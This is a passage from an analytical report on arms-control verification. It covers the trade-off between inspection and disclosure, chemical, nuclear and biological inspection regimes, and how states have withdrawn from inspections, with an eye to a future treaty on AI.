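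There is less evidence about visits. In 2004 the committee recommended that Argentina create a national body to inspect prisons, but little happened in the legislature for eight years. After the UN's prison-visiting subcommittee came in 2012, a senator urged his colleagues to act quickly because the visitors would return, and they passed the law that year. *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, compared 16 countries over three decades and found less torture where independent monitors could arrive unannounced and interview prisoners in private. The link was stronger for basic safeguards during detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer. APT, which campaigns for prison visits, commissioned the study. With only 16 countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of visits from that of other reforms made at the same time.

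Most of these conditions are missing in the countries with the worst records. They rarely have independent judges or newspapers that are free to criticise the police. Creamer and Simmons found that even alternative reports are less common where torture is systematic, because local groups there are much more reluctant than international ones to submit them.

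## Why rivals fear what inspectors might learn

Arms inspectors, unlike human rights monitors, often learn things that would help a foreign army. A visit that shows whether a base holds banned missiles also shows the base's layout and defences. The security risk of revealing these details can be large enough to prevent an agreement.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because an agreement would let the rival see too much. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't be the whole reason, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting its rival look. An agreement has to reveal enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that the rival could use the information to win a war or an arms race.

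### How the model works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain over how to divide something they both want, such as influence over a region. One of them might secretly arm, and the other monitors it. At the start of each round, the monitoring state either proposes a division or takes a costly step, such as going to war or building up its own forces. If it makes a proposal, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. Rejecting the offer leads to conflict, but even after accepting it, the arming state can invest in new weapons. The investment costs money and may fail, but success strengthens the arming state in all later bargaining.

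The monitoring state notices at once if the arming state succeeds, but it can miss an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. Spies and satellites give it some chance of detecting the attempt, and inspectors give it a better one. Inspectors may also bring home information that improves its prospects in a conflict with the arming state.

Without a deal, the arming state invests and keeps inspectors out. It excludes them to protect its position in case of a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that it isn't trying to hide the programme, since both sides know that it is investing.

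Under a deal, the arming state stops investing and gets a better division in return, and the deal ends if the monitoring state catches it cheating. When the alternative is immediate conflict, a deal with inspectors has to meet two conditions.

Transparency: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(N − H) − k

Security: 1 + δM + δ[λN + (1 − λ)H₀] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the weight that states give to the next round compared with this one. Each round is worth 1, so all the rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ).
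- λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds in a given round, and k is its cost.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not succeeded.
- M and H are what the monitoring state and the arming state would get from a conflict. H₀ is the arming state's value if it has kept inspectors out, and N is its value once it has armed.
- G is what the two gain by avoiding conflict, or 1/(1 − δ) − M − H.

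The transparency condition compares what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating with what it can expect to gain. The security condition adds up the most each state could get by openly breaking the deal. The monitoring state could attack in the next round, using what its inspectors have learned, while the arming state could expel the inspectors and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than everything there is to divide, no division will satisfy both states. A deal without inspectors has to meet only the transparency condition.

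The numbers below are invented. They are based on δ = 0.9, which means there is 10 to divide, and on λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, N = 9 and H₀ = 4.

| | No inspectors | Unrestricted inspection | Limited inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (τ) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring state's value from conflict (M) | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Arming state's value from conflict (H) | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Gain from avoiding conflict (G) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
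| Expected loss from cheating | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Expected gain from cheating | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Combined value of breaking the deal openly | Not applicable | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| **Result** | **No deal: cheating pays** | **No deal: inspectors learn too much** | **Deal** |

The agreement bans the same weapons in every column. Unrestricted inspectors would catch nine out of ten attempts to cheat, but they would also make an attack so attractive that the deal would collapse. Limited inspectors would catch only half, which is still enough to deter cheating. If unrestricted inspectors could somehow learn only about the banned weapons, M and H would stay at 5 and 4, and that deal would work too. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that if inspectors reveal nothing else of military value, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

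The paper's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect. In that version, no agreement is possible if the disclosure cost is too high for either state. Inspections under an AI treaty would therefore have to be safe enough for both the United States and China.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security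 Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. In recordings captured after the war, he and his officials worry that giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

This is good evidence that a state with nothing to hide may still obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that Iraq would otherwise have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and that there would have been no war. That is harder to believe, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years and planned to restart its weapons work once sanctions ended, so it had another reason to keep inspectors out. A US government that wanted Saddam gone might also have removed him even if he had opened every building.

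Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections and needed none, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily find them. Aircraft were much harder to monitor, because a factory making airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as Allied inspectors had done in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and a minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and if France learned how weak Britain was, it would stop believing the promise. So a disclosure cost can arise even when the inspectors come from a friendly country.

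The Cold War provides more direct evidence because officials wrote about the problem. A 1951 CIA estimate said that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. In 1963, a paper for the US arms control agency judged that Soviet leaders mainly feared revealing military targets, but also had a "fundamental objection" to any authority on their territory that they didn't control. This objection is a sovereignty cost, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out.

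A proposal to freeze both sides' missiles failed in 1964, partly because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. In 1972 the two sides signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit improved spy satellites for the agreement. But the Soviet Union also opposed the 1964 freeze because it would have been left with fewer weapons than the United States, so secrecy wasn't the only obstacle.

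In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections that revealed less. Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. When Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev objected in 1986 that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, the politicians overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would help the Americans.

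The theory is harder to test if a new leadership can decide that the same secrets matter less, because researchers then can't measure the disclosure cost separately from the politics of the time. They have to infer it from what officials wrote, and some of that record is misleading. The United States was sometimes so confident that the Soviet Union would refuse inspections that it proposed ones it would not have accepted itself. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending an agreement would have prevented without the disclosure problem.

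### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, so this can't explain why states limited warships but not drones. They argue that two features matter. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors will come across.

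They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, and studied 29 episodes. The table gives examples and the usual outcome.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

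"Dual Use Deception" describes a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely used across the armed forces and the economy. The only agreement the paper identifies there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology also has uses that are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to look closely. But nuclear plants are expensive, few in number and usually separate from other activities, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

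Anti-satellite weapons provide the most useful comparison. The superpowers negotiated over them three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. They reached agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone can't explain the failures. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to tell the two uses apart could reveal too much.

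Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why SALT I succeeded, even though Vaynman worked on both studies. In 1962 American analysts could already see the main Soviet launch sites, but the space programme and the military used the same rockets and facilities. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement more to this change, which made the missiles easier to recognise, than to better satellites. The 1962 and 1971 intelligence estimates support their explanation, though negotiators still needed satellites to count the silos.

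Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will fail. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from the outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. They also expect AI to be so widely used that this access would expose many other military and commercial secrets. However, their sample excludes enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, that only support or improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these. They believe that including such technologies would have strengthened the pattern, but they admit that states had little to gain from limiting most of them. States may have more to gain from limiting AI.

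A treaty that limited every training run above a certain size might also avoid part of the problem, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether the resulting model was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the interwar years, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been much easier to monitor than a ban on military ones, but the economy couldn't have done without civilian vehicles. A limit on all large training runs would likewise be easier to check, but it would restrict profitable civilian work and wouldn't remove the disclosure cost.

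### When political upheaval helps

The features of a technology change slowly, but governments sometimes reach agreements suddenly. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in a rival country can make an agreement more likely because foreign governments become less sure what the rival will do. A new leader or widespread protests may signal that foreign policy will change, but not how.

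The effect depends on what the other government believed before. If it was 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat, it had no reason to negotiate. When its confidence falls towards 50 per cent, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring, since the rival may still cheat. If it was confident the rival would not cheat, the two could rely on an informal understanding. New doubts give it a reason to want a written agreement, and light monitoring, such as exchanges of information, may be enough. Vaynman calls the first path "risking" and the second "hedging".

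Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. In the dissertation that preceded the book, Vaynman (2014) analyzed agreements from 1816 to 2007 statistically and found that, controlling for other factors, changes of leadership and public unrest each made agreements more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations.

Vaynman's main example of risking is the 1987 missile treaty. Three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home, including a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. Her example of hedging is the 1999 Lahore Declaration, in which India and Pakistan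 agreed to notify each other of certain tests. The two countries fought at Kargil later that year, so a lightly monitored agreement may do little to prevent conflict.

This evidence is hard to interpret because a new leader may change a country's intentions as well as make them harder to read. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and was willing to accept inspections, so an agreement might have followed even if American officials had understood him perfectly. Vaynman replies that foreign governments usually judge such changes badly at the time, so they have to negotiate before they know what the new leader intends. That is plausible for 1987, when Reagan's advisers were openly divided. Across a large set of countries, it is much harder to separate the effect of uncertainty about a new government from the effect of what that government wants.

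### Distrust, enforcement and the wish to win

Some scholars think distrust or domestic politics matters more than the disclosure cost. In the United States, hawks often opposed arms agreements because they doubted that anyone would catch Soviet cheating. Coe and Vaynman answer that the American and Soviet governments could have satisfied the hawks by adopting whatever inspections the most suspicious of them demanded, if those inspections had been safe. This argument holds only if the hawks would have believed the inspectors. A state may suspect that an international inspector is biased or, as in Iraq, that a rival's spies have joined the inspection team.

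Enforcement is a separate concern, because catching a violation achieves little if nobody responds. In the model, the monitoring state responds by ending the deal and returning to conflict or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a slow response need not ruin a deal. With perfect monitoring, the state would notice the violation at once and respond just as slowly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing. But this assumes the state stays as ready to respond during the deal as it would have been without one. A country that had stopped its largest training runs and let its engineers find other work would restart from further behind.

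States may also refuse limits because they expect to win. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a bargain that reflects its strength. Vaynman and Volpe add that the wish to win can't explain why states fail to limit weapons that both sides consider dangerous. But they accept that the balance of power matters, and note that China seems unwilling to discuss arms control until it catches up with the United States.

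One argument in the 2026 debate about AI is that states will want to win more than they did with nuclear weapons. Once both superpowers had arsenals that could survive an attack, a few hundred more warheads added little advantage, so neither side gave up much by accepting a limit. With AI, the leader might use its models to build better ones, pull further ahead and then stop anyone else from catching up. A government that expects a lasting monopoly would therefore give up far more by stopping than the superpowers did by limiting their arsenals.

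In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger prize doesn't by itself make a deal impossible. In the invented example, the deal with limited inspection survives even if the value of being armed rises from 9 to 9.9, which is almost all the value at stake. The speed of success matters more, because a state that can arm quickly is harder to catch in time. But the model assumes that both states know how likely an investment is to succeed and what each would get from a conflict. Nobody knows either of these things about frontier AI. If the United States and China each thought they had a 70 per cent chance of winning a lasting monopoly, each would demand more than half of the benefits in return for stopping, and no agreement could satisfy both, even if inspectors revealed nothing.

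## How weapons inspectorates limit what states give up

Negotiators can reduce what a state gives up by limiting what inspectors check, where they go and what they take away. They can also let the state cover sensitive equipment, reject individual inspectors, exempt some sites or withdraw from the agreement. Most of these limits also make it easier for a state to hide violations. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates have the longest experience with such limits.

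### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement lets inspectors check all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful programme, but only to verify that none of it has gone into weapons. The inspectors have no say over how many reactors the country builds.

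The state declares its stocks and describes its plants. Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements, much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 548 kg left, the unaccounted amount is 500 + 200 − 150 − 548 = 2 kg. The Agency treats 8 kg as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. To calculate the unaccounted amount, inspectors mainly need access to the points where material enters, leaves or is stored, and the standard agreement confines routine inspections to such "strategic points". The state therefore reveals fairly little about the process in between.

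Measurement error limits the method. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, ten times the Agency's threshold. Inspectors also went mostly to places the state had declared, which was a worse problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed its inspections while secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at a research centre the inspectors were visiting.

In 1997 the Agency's board responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site, and can take swabs to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. The host may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help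 someone build a bomb, but the Agency must still be able to satisfy itself that nothing illicit is happening there. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force.

### Nuclear-weapon states and Brazil's refusal

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept inspections, but all five have volunteered some civilian sites. President Lyndon Johnson offered American ones in 1967, partly because countries such as West Germany complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The American offer excludes sites of direct national security significance, and the US version of the Additional Protocol has a similar exclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only a few of the sites on offer, since it would learn little by confirming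 that a nuclear power had not diverted civilian material into bombs.

Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol partly because of these unequal terms. In its 2008 defence strategy, it said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also points out that it already admits inspectors from both the IAEA and a joint agency that it and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to treat membership of such a regional arrangement as an alternative to the protocol, so Brazil had less to lose by refusing it.

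Brazil also has secrets to protect. Its navy developed the country's centrifuges and is working on a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and would not let IAEA inspectors see them. The two sides agreed to keep the machines hidden but let inspectors see the pipes and valves connected to them, so that they could follow the uranium in and out. This managed access solved much of the disclosure problem at Resende, yet Brazil kept refusing the Additional Protocol. That suggests its objection to unequal treatment was more than a pretext, although the protocol would also have given inspectors access to other sites.

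### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention had 193 members by December 2025, and the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans much more than its routine inspections cover. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the ban applies to any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented, whereas routine inspections rely on lists of known chemicals. The lists spare companies a great deal of inspection but leave gaps. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was illegal as a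 weapon, but members did not add that family of agents to the lists until 2019.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections cover only declared sites. According to the American Chemical Society, the host has 12 hours after the team lands to bring it to the site, and the staff's opening briefing should last no more than three hours. To deal with hidden sites, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

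*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes in detail an invented example that 28 experts from eight countries worked through in 2002. In the example, the United States suspects a country called D.I.R.E. of making chemical weapons at a 700-acre industrial complex. Its evidence is a doctor's conversation with a worker, an intercepted telephone call and infrared images of unusual activity at night. The table compares the example's timetable with the treaty's limits, as listed in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

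| Hours from landing | In the invented case | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|
| −33 | The United States submits its request | The OPCW acknowledges it within 1 hour |
| −13 | D.I.R.E. learns that inspectors are coming, and where | At least 12 hours before the planned landing |
| 0 | The first 4 of 30 inspectors land | |
| 16 | D.I.R.E. proposes a different perimeter for the site | Within 24 hours of landing |
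| 33 | The team reaches the site | Within 36 hours of landing |
| 108 | Inspectors go inside | Within 108 hours of landing |
| 192 | The inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the host allows more |

The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of the request, but only by a three-quarters vote. That takes 31 of the 41 members, so a state with only a few allies can't block one.

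D.I.R.E. has 121 hours, or about five days, between learning of the inspection and having to let anyone in. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the gates. The treaty allows them to take air and soil samples from a strip around the fence and to check vehicles as they leave, but not to search people or private cars. Someone could easily carry out a hard drive containing model weights under these rules, though smuggling out a production line for nerve agent would be hard.

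Once the inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access. It can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also limit inspectors to a sample of rooms. In the invented case, D.I.R.E. lets them into 5 of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. If one room contained illegal work, the inspectors would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. If three rooms did, the chance of missing all of them would fall to about 26 per cent. This kind of sampling is therefore much more likely to detect a large operation than a small one.

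On the way out, the team leader notices a high-security area and asks to see it. The officials refuse because it was not in the sample. The treaty requires a host that withholds access to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it complies, for example by letting inspectors look in from the doorway, but D.I.R.E. offers no alternative. It also refuses to let the team sample drums that seem to contain chemical waste, offering samples from the waste-treatment plant instead. The inspectors leave with unanswered questions, having found no listed chemicals, and D.I.R.E. demands compensation from the United States for a frivolous accusation.

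Britain had better results in practice inspections at its own government sites. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access. This is good evidence that managed access can protect secrets, but weaker evidence that it would satisfy a suspicious rival, because the practice teams had only about ten members and the hosts wanted the exercise to work. Even in these exercises, inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful.

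### Why nobody has requested one

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997. A 2003 instruction, repeated in OPCW (2025), requires the OPCW to be ready for one at all times.

A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. As in the invented case, the accuser may also end up worse off if inspectors find nothing. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

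Members also have gentler ways to raise a concern. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, says it avoided the word "non-compliance" for many early failures and sent help instead. At the end of 1999 almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, often because governments lacked the laws or technical staff to prepare them, a problem that challenge inspections were poorly suited to address.

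This cooperative approach worked much less well in Syria. In April 2018 a gas attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people, according to Greengarden (2020), who argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a member state should have requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states don't make such requests when a great power protects the suspected violator, as Russia protected Syria. This can't be the whole explanation, since Iran had no comparable protector in 2002. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would probably lead to more inspections, but governments would lose control over when they happen, which is itself a sovereignty cost.

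The right to a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even though no state has used it. It evidently did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The limits in American law

In 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the law took back some of what the treaty had granted. It lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and it prohibits inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States. If the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

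The warrant rule is compatible with the treaty in principle, because the treaty lets a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The president's veto is much harder to reconcile with the treaty, which lets a host restrict what inspectors see for security reasons but not turn them away altogether. A refusal could therefore be lawful in the United States and still break the treaty.

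The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the convention worried other countries would copy the exemptions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that those countries would use the exemptions against American requests. The prediction remains untested for challenge inspections, but an American president who requested one abroad would have to explain why the United States had reserved the right to refuse.

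The same law gives American companies unusual protection against disclosure. A company that believes inspectors have taken its trade secrets can sue the US government, which may not claim immunity. Once the company has presented enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove it. If the government has to pay for something an inspector did, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions. An inspector who causes such a payment by leaking business secrets can also be barred from the United States, along with a spouse and young children. These rules shift some of the loss from disclosure to the government that agreed to the inspections, without stopping inspectors from doing their job. They would be less useful if a foreign government kept the leak secret.

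### Choosing inspectors and protecting what they learn

A state can usually reject inspectors it doesn't trust. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments receive inspectors' names in advance and may object to any, but they can't remove an accepted inspector from a team after being notified of its visit. This prevents a host from using objections to delay the team. For a challenge inspection, the OPCW also excludes citizens of the accusing and accused states. The accusing state may send an observer, who gets only the access the host grants.

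The IAEA's rules allow a state to withdraw its approval of inspectors. This power is meant to keep out spies, but a state can also use it to exclude the people who know its programme best, and Iran has used it to weaken the Agency. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, who according to the Agency made up about a third of its core group there. Iran was within its formal rights, but the Agency complained that the decision seriously affected its work.

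Confidentiality rules apply to what inspectors learn. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex that binds members as fully as the main text, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may not look for unrelated information and must discard any they pick up by accident. The host state sees a draft of the report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to keep confidential details out of the version it circulates, though the OPCW makes the final decision.

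Governments have trouble keeping an inspectorate's conclusions secret. The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran are confidential, but news agencies often describe them within hours of their reaching member states. These leaks can embarrass a government, but they don't show that raw inspection data leaks as easily, because far fewer people see it. Still, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that states will let a third party do the monitoring only if they trust it to keep each side's secrets.

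### The collapse of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, and by spring 2001 the chairman had produced a complete draft. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production sites, opened some of these to random visits, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. The draft relied heavily on managed access, and the host would largely decide what visitors saw during random visits.

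In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that amendments could not fix it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to detect cheating while putting biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The talks required consensus, so they stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

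American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits for years. A company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe that makes its product and the conditions in which it grows. A few stolen cells may be enough to grow the whole strain, whereas someone who steals a chemical still has to work out how to manufacture it. A false accusation of making germ weapons could also ruin a company's reputation, even if a later report cleared it.

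Mahley criticised the inspections as both too weak and too revealing. Both criticisms can be true because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, which puts biological weapons in the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But several European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the draft, so fear for trade secrets can't fully explain the American decision. Secret biodefence research was probably important too. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several American projects that inspectors from other countries might have found alarming.

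### How states leave or shut inspectors out

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites that it thought held nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites and objected to the IAEA's use of American satellite pictures. The next month it announced that it would leave the treaty.

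Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and later agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the following month with immediate effect, claiming that it had already served all but one day of its notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had noticed the discrepancy within months, but the exit clause let North Korea leave once they had. Egel and Vaynman note that few other states followed it, so one defection need not destroy an agreement.

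New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows that inspections can end before a treaty does. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design. The system worked for nine years, until both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

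Inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, saying sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling to the United States on equal terms. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Ukraine had attacked Russian bases, with Western help according to Putin, and he called it absurd for the United States to ask to inspect them. The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no clause for suspension, so the United States called the move legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

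Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while shutting inspectors out of its most important sites. It accepted very intrusive monitoring under a 2015 deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's parliament then passed a law that sends every inspection request to the Supreme National Security Council, as Iran's foreign ministry spokesman explained in ABNA's *Grossi*. Inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites by November 2025, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*.

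A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance in September, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant that month. On 15 November, deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said Iran would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

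Gharibabadi also said the Agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. This is a direct disclosure cost, because an accurate damage report could help an attacker choose what to bomb next. But Iran may also have something to hide. The Agency has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also does not know exactly where at Isfahan Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses, the Agency's inability to check the uranium does not prove that Iran has diverted it.

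The Russian and Iranian governments both stopped inspections without leaving a treaty. In both cases, inspectors were asking to enter sites that an enemy had recently attacked. The managed access rules let a state protect designs and documents, but not hide whether a building is still standing.

### Two parties or many

Egel and Vaynman recommend a two-party agreement when a government mainly fears one rival, and a wider one when the threat could come from anywhere and most states can comply easily. The format also affects who inspects. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. In wider agreements, they did so about half the time and otherwise used an international body.

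A separate 2026 coding of 128 agreements from the same database found that wider membership was associated with weaker inspection. Inspection rights and heavy duties were concentrated in two-party agreements, while wider ones gave members more chances to consult and fewer real powers to inspect. The results of Chennery and colleagues complicate this picture, because international bodies accounted for only 21 per cent of the mechanisms in their sample but for 9 of the 13 that allowed challenge inspections. International bodies also tended to have access to wider areas, whereas states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items, as the Americans and Russians did with missiles.

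Both comparisons count what treaties allow, which can differ greatly from what happens. The OPCW's challenge inspections, for example, have never been used. Chennery and colleagues made their comparison during a short online research event, using mechanisms dated 1959 to 2015. Several of the 99 mechanisms often come from one treaty, so a few detailed agreements between Washington and Moscow can strongly influence the two-party figures. The pattern also does not show that adding members weakens inspection. The superpowers may have demanded close inspection because they feared each other's missiles, and might have demanded it in a wider treaty too.

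## What AI inspectors would check and what each check would reveal

An AI monitoring body could deal only with governments or send its own inspectors into data centres. This choice largely determines what rivals might learn, because an inspector who never enters a company's building has few chances to discover its secrets.

### Who would inspect whom

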